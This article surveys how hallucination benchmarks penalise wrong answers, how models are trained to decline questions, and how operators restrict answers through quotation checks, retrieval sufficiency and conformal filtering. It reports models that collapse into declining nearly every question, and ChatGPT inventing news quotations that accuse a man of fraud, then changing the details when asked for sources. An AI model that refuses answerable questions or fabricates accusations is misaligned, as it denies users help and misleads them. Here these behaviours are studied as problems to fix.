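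The weights in a leaderboard's index can also create an unintended penalty for wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. If a model gets 50% of the questions right and 10% wrong, an additional guess raises the index only if the guess has more than about a 56% chance of being right. If the model gets 20% right and 10% wrong, the threshold is about 40%.

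A correct answer can sometimes lower the index. If a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and declines 10, then correctly answering one of the declined questions would raise its accuracy by 1 point, which adds 0.10 to the index. But the same 22 errors would then make up 71% of the questions it didn't get right, up from about 69%, which subtracts 0.11. The net score doesn't have this problem, because each answer adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

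### Wrong answer keys and questions without an answer

Penalties increase the effect of mistakes in the reference answers on a model's score. Suppose 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong, and a model gives the true answer to every question. With a penalty of 3, its average score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80. With a penalty of 9 it is 0.50, and with a penalty of 19 it is zero, so the model would do just as well by declining every question. A test with a threshold of 95% therefore needs an answer key that is more than 95% correct. The grader, which in the case study was the language model GPT-4.1, also needs to be more than 95% accurate.

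Some questions have no single correct answer. In the preprint's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. The best response may be to ask which the user means, but a test with only the categories "correct", "wrong" and "declined" has none for that response. It also has no good category for a cautious answer such as "sometime in autumn" when the answer key contains an exact date. AA-Omniscience counts partial answers separately from wrong ones, and they neither add to nor subtract from the net score.

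If nobody could know the answer, declining is correct and should earn full credit. For example, one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is "unknown". AbstentionBench, mentioned in the previous section, also includes questions of this kind. These tests complement a penalty for wrong answers, because a model can decline when it can't recall a fact and still accept a question with a false premise.

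### From short questions to long answers

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use questions with short answers, so their scores are only indirect evidence of how a model performs when writing biographies, reports or legal briefs. A model writing a biography can include or omit each date and name separately, instead of answering or declining once, and it can leave out a doubtful detail without writing "I don't know".

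The preprint handles long answers by counting a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though it suggests that considering the number of falsehoods would be natural. The strict rule would discourage long answers almost entirely. An answer with 50 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, has only about a 36% chance of containing no errors. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model should decline to write it, even though we would expect 49 of its 50 claims to be true.

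Applying the penalty to each claim is more reasonable. At a threshold of 75%, the model would include the claims it considers more than 75% likely and leave out the rest. But padding would then raise the score, as it does with the percentage of supported claims. A tester would therefore have to limit the number of claims that count or give points only for those the question calls for.

Some tests of long-form work penalize hallucinations. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. But a document that leaves out a required point also gets no credit, so a model that doesn't know the point can't lower its score by inventing it. To remove that incentive, the test would have to score a document that says the point is missing higher than one that fills the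 gap with a falsehood.

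## Training a model to decline

The scoring rules in the previous section can also serve as rewards in training. A developer grades the model's responses to questions with known answers, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is a model that declines only the questions it would get wrong. Declining questions it would have answered correctly is called over-abstention, and in the worst case the model declines everything.

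### Relabeling the questions a model gets wrong

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set.
2. Keep the correct answer for each question that the model gets right, and replace it with "I don't know" for each question that the model gets wrong.
3. Train the model on the resulting examples.

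In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a cautious version of R-Tuning that sampled 256 responses per question and relabeled a question only if all were wrong. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2%, probably because it also trains the model to state facts it never learned. R-Tuning lowered the share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 33.5%, but it also lowered the share of correct answers from 32.1% to 19.9%.

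Over-abstention can be much worse on questions unlike those in the training set. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used R-Tuning to train the same model on questions that people had typed into Google. Before the training, the model answered 81.7% of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly. Afterwards, it answered 10.3% correctly and declined 87.8%.

Labels made for one model don't fit another, because models differ in which questions they can answer correctly. In tests by An and Xu, Llama 3 8B answered 68.4% of a set of trivia questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 51.7%, so Llama was right and Qwen was wrong on at least 16.7% of the questions. Labels made for Qwen would train Llama to decline those questions, and labels made for Llama would train Qwen to answer them instead of declining.

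### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a fixed list of questions to decline, because it rewards the model's own responses. A reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else encourages guessing, as accuracy scores do. A three-outcome reward gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for abstaining. An answer with a probability *p* of being correct then has an expected reward of

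*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

Answering pays if this is more than *r*, which means

*p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

With *r* = 0, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 75%, the same as for a test that subtracts 3 points for an error. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.2, so the model should give it if *r* is 0 and decline if *r* is 0.5.

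TruthRL uses *r* = 0. Wei and colleagues also tried two other values on CRAG, a set of factual questions for which the model received retrieved documents. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
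| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The recommended reward for abstaining is *r* = 0, because it gives the highest score when wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones. However, that score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with *r* = 0.5 would come first, with about 52 points to 49.

The same reward can affect two models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

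| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast at *r* = 0 is large. A developer can't simply copy the value that worked for another model.

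Reinforcement learning also can't reward a response the model never gives. On math problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, and with *r* = −0.25 it never learned to decline. Jha and colleagues therefore tried supervised training first, with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with *r* = −0.5, this model declined 39% of the problems, but 43% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 34% for the model that never declined. Choosing the examples by R-Tuning's rule instead of at random gave even worse results. Jha and colleagues attribute these results to the share of "I don't know" responses, which was about 60% after the supervised round.

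### How a group of answers produces a learning signal

Most of these methods use an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the program compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages for four groups of eight responses with *r* = 0.

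| Group of eight | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| 1 correct, 4 wrong, 3 abstentions | +1.98 | −0.90 | +0.54 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 8 abstentions | | | 0 |

If all eight responses are abstentions, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if an answer would have been correct.

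When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, its advantages are the same for every *r* above −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference between the two rewards. A reward of −0.9 would therefore push the model towards abstaining as strongly as a reward of 0.5. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, such groups were the most common of those that affect abstention. They call the result an "abstention trap". In one of their runs with *r* = 0, the model soon declined every question and stopped learning.

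### Fitting the reward to the question

A fixed reward doesn't depend on how well the model can answer a particular question. Wei and colleagues tried to improve TruthRL by giving +1 for "I don't know" on questions that the model had consistently failed before training, but the score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels marking these questions became outdated as the model learned. Several later methods measure the model's ability during training.

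| Method | What determines the reward for declining |
|---|---|
| TruthRL | Nothing: it is always 0 |
| KARL | Whether any answer in the group is correct |
| TIAR | The share of correct answers among those in the group |
| AWA-RL | The success rate on the question before this training, adjusted for how often the model is declining |
| FISCORE | How many of ten sampled answers agree |

KARL gives an abstention −1 if any response in the group is correct and +1 if none is. To keep the model from learning to abstain too often, training has two stages. In the first, a correct answer to half of the questions earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so a group of only wrong answers and abstentions on those questions has no effect on training. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

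On the Google questions, KARL raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from 38.7% to 42.7% and lowered the share it answered incorrectly from 55.3% to 16.7%. With TruthRL's reward, the model answered 34.9% correctly and 11.5% incorrectly. It therefore answered more questions with KARL, but 28% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 25% with TruthRL's reward.

One reason may be that KARL's rule favors answering even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight are all answers, each correct with probability *p*. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than answering only if (1 − *p*)⁷ > *p*, which is true when *p* is below about 20%.

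*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with TruthRL's rewards and computes the advantages as usual. It then adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers that are correct. In the group with one correct and four wrong answers, *p̂* is 0.2, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.54 to 1.14. In the group with five correct answers and one wrong one, it falls from −0.71 to −1.37. TIAR adjusts the advantage instead of the reward because changing the reward would also shift the group mean, which would weaken the signal for correct answers on hard questions.

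TIAR's gains were small. In a single training run, it did better than TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions. It doesn't help when all eight responses are abstentions, because *p̂* can't be calculated.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, developed AWA-RL for search agents, which look things up several times before they answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The basic reward for abstaining is

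*r* = 1 − *p*^γ,

where *p* is the success rate on that question of an earlier version of the agent, which had been trained without a reward for declining. The number γ, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, answering pays if *p* is above 50%. At γ = 0.2, the setting they prefer, it pays above about 25%. The program also lowers the reward when the agent declines more often than expected, and raises it when the agent declines less often.

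In a Qwen2.5 7B agent that had first learned from examples of good searches, AWA-RL raised the share of answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy over all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 for declining gave 64.9% and 48.8% on the same two measures. Without the example searches, a fixed reward of only 0.05 led the agent to decline 99.9% of the questions. This was far from the best strategy, because answering had a higher expected reward than declining at any success rate above 5%, and an agent trained with no reward for declining got 49.3% right.

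An and Xu's method, FISCORE, uses agreement instead of the success rate. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure", where "unsure" counts as declining. A program groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The model earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten agree with it, and for marking it "unsure" otherwise. If six answers date Marie Curie's chemistry prize to 1911, three to 1903 and one to 1912, the model is rewarded for marking the first six "sure" and the other four "unsure".

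An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on fill-in-the-blank facts and tested it on trivia. Their method lowered its accuracy from 68.4% to 61.7%, while R-Tuning lowered it to 26.3%. But on questions like those in the training set, R-Tuning scored slightly higher on their combined measure of answering and declining well.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Training can end in constant abstention even without GRPO. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and λ is 4.5. Answering then pays above 82%, and the three obvious strategies have these average rewards:

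- answer everything: 0.55 − 0.45 × 4.5 = −1.475
- answer only the easy half: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5) = 0.225
- decline everything: 0

The best strategy is to answer the easy half, but training can lead the model to decline everything. The hard questions push it towards abstaining, and because the same parameters handle all questions, it also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones. The signal that could reverse this then fades. Let *P* be the probability that the model answers a question, and *v* the log-odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). In the simplest case, where each question has its own *v*, the training signal is

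*P*(1 − *P*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

*m* is the expected reward for answering. The second term comes from the KL penalty, a common safeguard that pulls the model back towards its original behavior *v*₀ with strength β. Both terms are multiplied by *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 50% but only about 0.001 when *P* is 0.1%, so the reward and the penalty both have very little effect when *P* is that small.

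Che and colleagues prove that this collapse can happen only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited confidence signal, and the model can choose to abstain during training. During the collapse, the average reward in the example rises from −1.475 towards zero, which looks like progress. Developers should therefore also track coverage, especially on questions the model is known to answer correctly.

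In an experiment with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the researchers held 500 such questions out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering one fell from 100% to less than 1%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000.

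GRPO, which these runs did not use, adds another problem. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. A lone correct answer gets +√7. The size of the penalty has no effect in these groups, so when answers are rare, the model learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, instead of above the intended threshold. With λ = 4.5, it would learn to answer questions on which it has a 60% chance of being right, although each such answer loses 1.2 points on average.

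TruthRL and TIAR set λ to 1, so this distortion doesn't affect their threshold. Che and colleagues add that their training data, some of which includes retrieved documents, may not meet the first condition for collapse. The results for the two models on medical questions fit this explanation. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% correctly, so answering everything would earn an average of −0.06. That is less than an abstention earns at *r* = 0 or 0.3, the two settings at which Granite mostly stopped answering. Qwen, which never collapsed, answered 67.5% correctly before training, for an average of 0.35, more than any abstention reward that Jha and colleagues tried.

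### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues' solution is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *c*, and the operator sets a threshold only when the model goes into use. The reward is

α*y* + 1 − (*y* − *c*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is the Brier score from the section on confidence, turned around so that higher is better.

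The reward for correctness needs a weight α of more than 1. Without this reward, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence would earn 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. With α = 2, the answer given with 30% confidence earns 1.39 on average, and the wrong answer still earns 1.

The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same mix of questions. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read the model's confidence from its activations with a linear probe, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to state its confidence in words. They also tested only short questions and models from the Qwen2.5 family.

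Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to output its probability of being correct. They used Qwen3 4B, math problems, and rewards that, like the Brier score, are highest for an honest probability. On a hard math test, their model's gain in the ratio of correct answers to hallucinations, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, which were unlike its training data, it was about as well calibrated as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer correctly. A model's knowledge and its ability to judge its own answers therefore seem to be partly separate.

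According to Pan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also used a three-outcome reward with a stated risk level *t*, in which abstaining earns 2*t* − 1. Substituting this for *r* in (1 + *r*)/2 gives a threshold of *t*, so a user who wants answers only above 90% confidence would set *t* to 0.9.

### Questions that no model could answer

One model may know Marie Curie's birthplace when another doesn't, but no model can answer a question that leaves out necessary information or rests on a false premise. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give the example of a math problem that defines *x* and then asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. They distinguish such questions from ambiguous ones, whose meaning is unclear. Unlike R-Tuning's labels, the label "unanswerable" is the same for every model, so a developer can reuse it.

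Reasoning models probably did worse at declining such questions in AbstentionBench partly because reinforcement learning for math usually uses only solvable problems, so abstaining never earns a reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that such training could reduce refusal rates by more than 80%, with models confidently answering unanswerable questions instead. When unanswerable math problems made up 10% of the training data, refusals largely recovered, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement also carried over to factual questions.

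Abstain-R1 trains a model to say what is missing as well as to decline. Leaving aside points for the correct format, its rewards are:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. On a test built from similar sources, the 3-billion-parameter model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of cases, up from 0.6%. It wrongly declined 20.4% of answerable questions, up from 18.8%. On Abstain-QA, a separate test, the rate of declining unanswerable questions rose less, from 30.0% to 40.1%.

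Without Abstain-R1's penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined 36.2% of them. But with the penalty, a wrong answer to an answerable question scores higher than "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know someone's birthday does better by guessing. The reward therefore teaches the model to recognize faulty questions but not gaps in its own knowledge. A developer who wants the model to recognize both needs to combine this reward with one that penalizes wrong answers.

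### Where the grades come from

All of these methods need a grader with access to the right answers. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, because a program only has to compare letters. For free-form answers, KARL, TIAR and AWA-RL used a language model to compare each response with a reference answer. Abstain-R1 used reference explanations written by the model DeepSeek-V3, and a small model checked whether the trained model's explanation matched. A valid explanation that differed from the reference could therefore receive a reward of 0.3 instead of 1.

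Grading errors shift the success rate below which the model learns to decline. If *r* is 0 and the grader rejects 20% of correct answers, a question the model gets right 60% of the time appears to have a success rate of 48%, so the model learns to decline it. If the grader instead accepts 20% of wrong answers, a real success rate of 40% appears to be 52%, and the model learns to answer. The judge used to train TIAR had matched human labels only 82.3% of the time in an earlier check. Che and colleagues warn that a judge that gives credit for vague answers would also distort their confidence reward.

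Using several judges helps with some of these errors. When Wei and colleagues had three models grade TruthRL's answers, the share marked wrong ranged only from 18.2% to 20.2%. But all three judges relied on the same reference answers, so any error in the reference answers would affect all three sets of grades.

If the reference answer wrongly gives 1912 as the year of Curie's chemistry prize, training rewards 1912 and penalizes 1911. Under KARL's rule, if seven responses in a group give 1911 and one is "I don't know", the program classifies the question as one the model can't answer and rewards the abstention. The model then becomes more likely to decline a question it answered correctly seven times.

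Even with correct grades, training a model to decline can affect some topics more than others. Zhang and colleagues point out that models tend to do worse on topics related to minority cultures and less widely used languages. If the reward for declining depends on the model's success rate, the model will learn to decline more questions about those topics. This is safer than inventing answers, but people who ask about those topics will more often get no answer.

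## Restricting what a trained model may assert

A model that has learned to decline some questions can still state a falsehood in any answer it gives. A chatbot's operator can therefore restrict its answers, with rules that range from showing only quotations to withholding answers when the model's confidence falls below a chosen level. Stricter rules exclude more kinds of error but leave more questions unanswered.

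### Showing only quotations

An extractive system, such as Google's featured snippets, answers only with passages from existing texts. Henderson and colleagues describe versions that combine sources, either by supporting a short extracted answer with quotations from several pages or by joining quotations into a paragraph.

Every word then comes from a source that the reader can open. But the system can't summarize, calculate or put a legal text into simpler language. If asked how many years passed between Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes, it could quote one page that gives 1903 and another that gives 1911, but it could answer "eight years" only if a source contained those words. Henderson and colleagues add that using a source's own words can raise copyright concerns.

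The guarantee covers only the wording of a quotation, not whether it is true or relevant. Google's seizure advice was an exact quotation, and a paragraph of accurate quotations can still mislead if their order suggests the wrong cause.

### Checking what stands in quotation marks

A looser rule lets the model write freely but requires every quotation to be genuine. The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed this in March 2023 in *Large Libel Models*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog. He had asked ChatGPT about a man he calls R.R., and it replied that R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud. When he asked for quotations, it supplied some attributed to *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The Washington Post*. Volokh could find neither the quotations nor any record of a prosecution.

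A program can carry out the check in four steps:

1. Find each passage in quotation marks and the source that the answer names for it.
2. Retrieve that source.
3. Search it for the passage, ignoring differences in layout but not in words or numbers.
4. If there is no match, delete the quotation and any statement that depends on it.

A match proves that the quoted words occur in the named source. It doesn't show that the source is right, that the person credited with the words said them, or that the context supports the model's use of them. A false statement without quotation marks also passes the check.

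In the Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh describes checking quotations against the training data instead of the named source. This check is weaker because a real Reuters sentence about another man's guilty plea would pass. If checking is infeasible, he suggests that chatbots stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals, since the marks signal that the words are real. Removing them would make a false accusation less convincing but would not correct it.

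Volokh also suggests that a chatbot automatically recheck any answer that accuses someone of misconduct. ChatGPT had told him that a professor faced allegations of plagiarism, then withdrew the statement when he asked for details. But a recheck by the same model isn't enough. In the conversation about R.R., ChatGPT apologized when asked for its source, but changed the year of the guilty plea from 2019 to 2018 and added a second crime.

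### Training a model to quote more

Quote-Tuning, which Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Verifiable by Design*, trains a model to use more wording from a trusted corpus, so that readers have less to verify. It is the reverse of ParaPO, which trains a model to copy less. The method has four steps:

1. Have the model write several answers to each question.
2. Score each answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that occur in Wikipedia. A Bloom filter does the lookup.
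3. Pair an answer that has a high score with one of similar length that has a clearly lower score.
4. Train the model to prefer the first answer in each pair.

This raised the average score of Llama 2 7B from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions people had typed into Google. When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the original model answered LeBron James, while the tuned model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, largely in Wikipedia's words. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although the tuned model seemed to decline to answer more often. It lost less than two percentage points on each of four tests of general ability.

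Quote-Tuning doesn't forbid any output, so it can't guarantee anything about what the model writes. A match of 25 characters is only about four or five words, and the score doesn't distinguish many short matches from a few long ones. A model can therefore join genuine fragments into a false sentence. The Bloom filter also doesn't store where each match came from, so a reader needs a separate search to find the Wikipedia page.

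### Answering only from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. The operator can then instruct the model to answer only from those passages and to decline if they don't contain the answer. The model can summarize and combine sources, but it may not follow these instructions.

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, give the example of a question about when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director and another mentions an award for the film, but neither gives a birth year. A search by meaning returns the closest passages even when the collection doesn't contain the answer.

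*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls documents sufficient for a question if they contain enough information for a definite and plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer in the documents may still be false, so the definition concerns groundedness, not truth.

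Giving a model documents can make it less cautious about answering. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is desirable, because documents supply answers. But when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined.

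Those models are now old, but newer tests show the same problem. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They used 300 questions with sufficient documents and 300 without. These are five of the results:

| Model | Answered despite insufficient documents | Declined despite sufficient documents |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
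| Qwen3 32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.7% | 12.7% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

All 12 models are small compared with commercial chatbots. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tested ten leading models on questions that take several searches and also found systematic failures. In some runs the model made up an answer, and in others it kept searching until it ran out of attempts.

An instruction can work much better than Chen and colleagues' figures suggest. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two parts. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to admit gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

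This was a pilot with 30 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge. Mohammadi cites another study in which such an instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when the evidence was misleading. That may explain the difference, since many of Chen and colleagues' insufficient passages name the right people and events.

After the instruction, the main remaining error was overstatement. For example, the source material said that most programs require a test score of 6.5, and a model concluded that "the score needed is 6.5". On the parts of questions that the source material covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 found such overstatements in 2% of its own answers and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Operators should check words such as "most" and "may" against the source.

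A model that declines whenever the documents are insufficient also withholds answers it would have gotten right. Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, mostly from memory. They used a sufficiency check together with the model's own confidence to decide when to decline, and the share of correct answers among those the model gave rose by 2 to 10 percentage points. This method suits an operator who wants true answers from any source, but not one who has promised that every answer comes from the documents.

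A model can also decline to answer too readily. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at declining when the evidence was insufficient, but smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B often declined questions that the documents did answer.

Rewarding a model for declining doesn't necessarily solve this. Chen and colleagues point out that the reward trains the model to recognize which questions it can answer from its training, rather than which ones the documents answer. They built a separate program, RINSE, that runs before the model answers. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. RINSE ranked sufficient documents above insufficient ones 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing.

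An operator can also combine this restriction with a quotation check. *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, must find a supporting sentence before it answers. If the evidence is insufficient, it can search again.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Conformal factuality keeps the parts of an answer that are likely to be right and deletes the rest. It needs no documents when it answers, but it does need a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that people have already checked. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe the procedure:

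1. Split each calibration answer into claims and give every claim a confidence score. One method that worked well generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
2. Have people mark each claim as correct or incorrect.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims.
4. From these thresholds, choose one that is high enough for the desired share of answers.
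5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and have a language model join the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose the false date in the Curie paragraph appears in two of the five extra answers, and every other claim appears in at least four. A threshold of 3 removes the date and keeps the other seven claims.

With *n* calibration answers and an error allowance of α, the operator sorts the *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and takes number

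*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 99 answers and an allowance of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the operator uses the 90th smallest threshold. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, though nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, this threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 is therefore 90%, and in that case the chosen threshold removes every false claim. (A small random number added to each score breaks ties.)

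A stricter allowance needs more examples. With 99 answers, an allowance of 1% already requires the highest threshold in the set.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. About 25–30% of its biographies were free of false claims, and deleting roughly half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On questions typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers from 78% to 93%. On math problems, deleting about 10% of the steps raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

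One shortened biography kept a journalist's career but lost his birth date and award nominations. In another case, GPT-4 listed four people named John Estes, and only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes remained in the shortened text.

The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the calibration set. A threshold chosen on biographies of famous people may be too low for biographies of obscure people. Even when the new questions do resemble the calibration set, the 90% is an average over all questions. If 80% of the questions are about famous people and 20% are about obscure people, the average is 90% when 98% of the answers about famous people and only 58% of the answers about obscure people are free of error.

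An empty answer also counts as correct. If the method empties 40% of the answers and another 10% contain an error, the operator has kept a promise that 90% of answers are correct, but one in six of the non-empty answers contains an error. False claims with high scores make the method delete more. If ten of the 99 calibration answers contain a false claim with the highest possible score, the 90th smallest threshold deletes every claim.

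Deleting individual claims works better for biographies than for arguments, because a step in a proof may make no sense without the one before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that Mohri and Hashimoto require only that each remaining claim be supported by the truth.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A simpler restriction is to show or withhold the whole answer. This leaves the wording unchanged, and the operator can change the threshold for showing an answer at any time. A model trained to abstain, by contrast, answers a more or less fixed share of questions, and it may or may not be better at choosing which ones to decline.

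*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared TruthRL with a threshold on semantic entropy, applied to the same models before training. At equal coverage, about 84% of the questions that either method declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. TruthRL did better overall because its training had also improved the answers.

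Withholding answers and correcting them through training can both lower the error rate. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If a program withholds 20 answers, 15 of them wrong, then 25 of the remaining 80 are wrong, or 31%. If training also corrects a net four of the remaining answers, the error rate falls to 21 in 80, or 26%, even though the program is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

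Their method, TAPS, keeps these two jobs separate:

1. Train the model only for accuracy, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.
2. For each new question, have the model answer, estimate its confidence with a separate program, and withhold the answer if the confidence is below the threshold.

Only the second step restricts what users see, and it can withhold the guesses that the first encourages.

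The researchers tested TAPS on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions and no documents. The table gives the average error rate among answers, at the same coverage as the abstention-trained model in each row. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method, and the methods in the last two columns use a probe to estimate confidence.

| Abstention-trained model | Its error rate | Threshold on the original model | TAPS |
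|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (*r* = 0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

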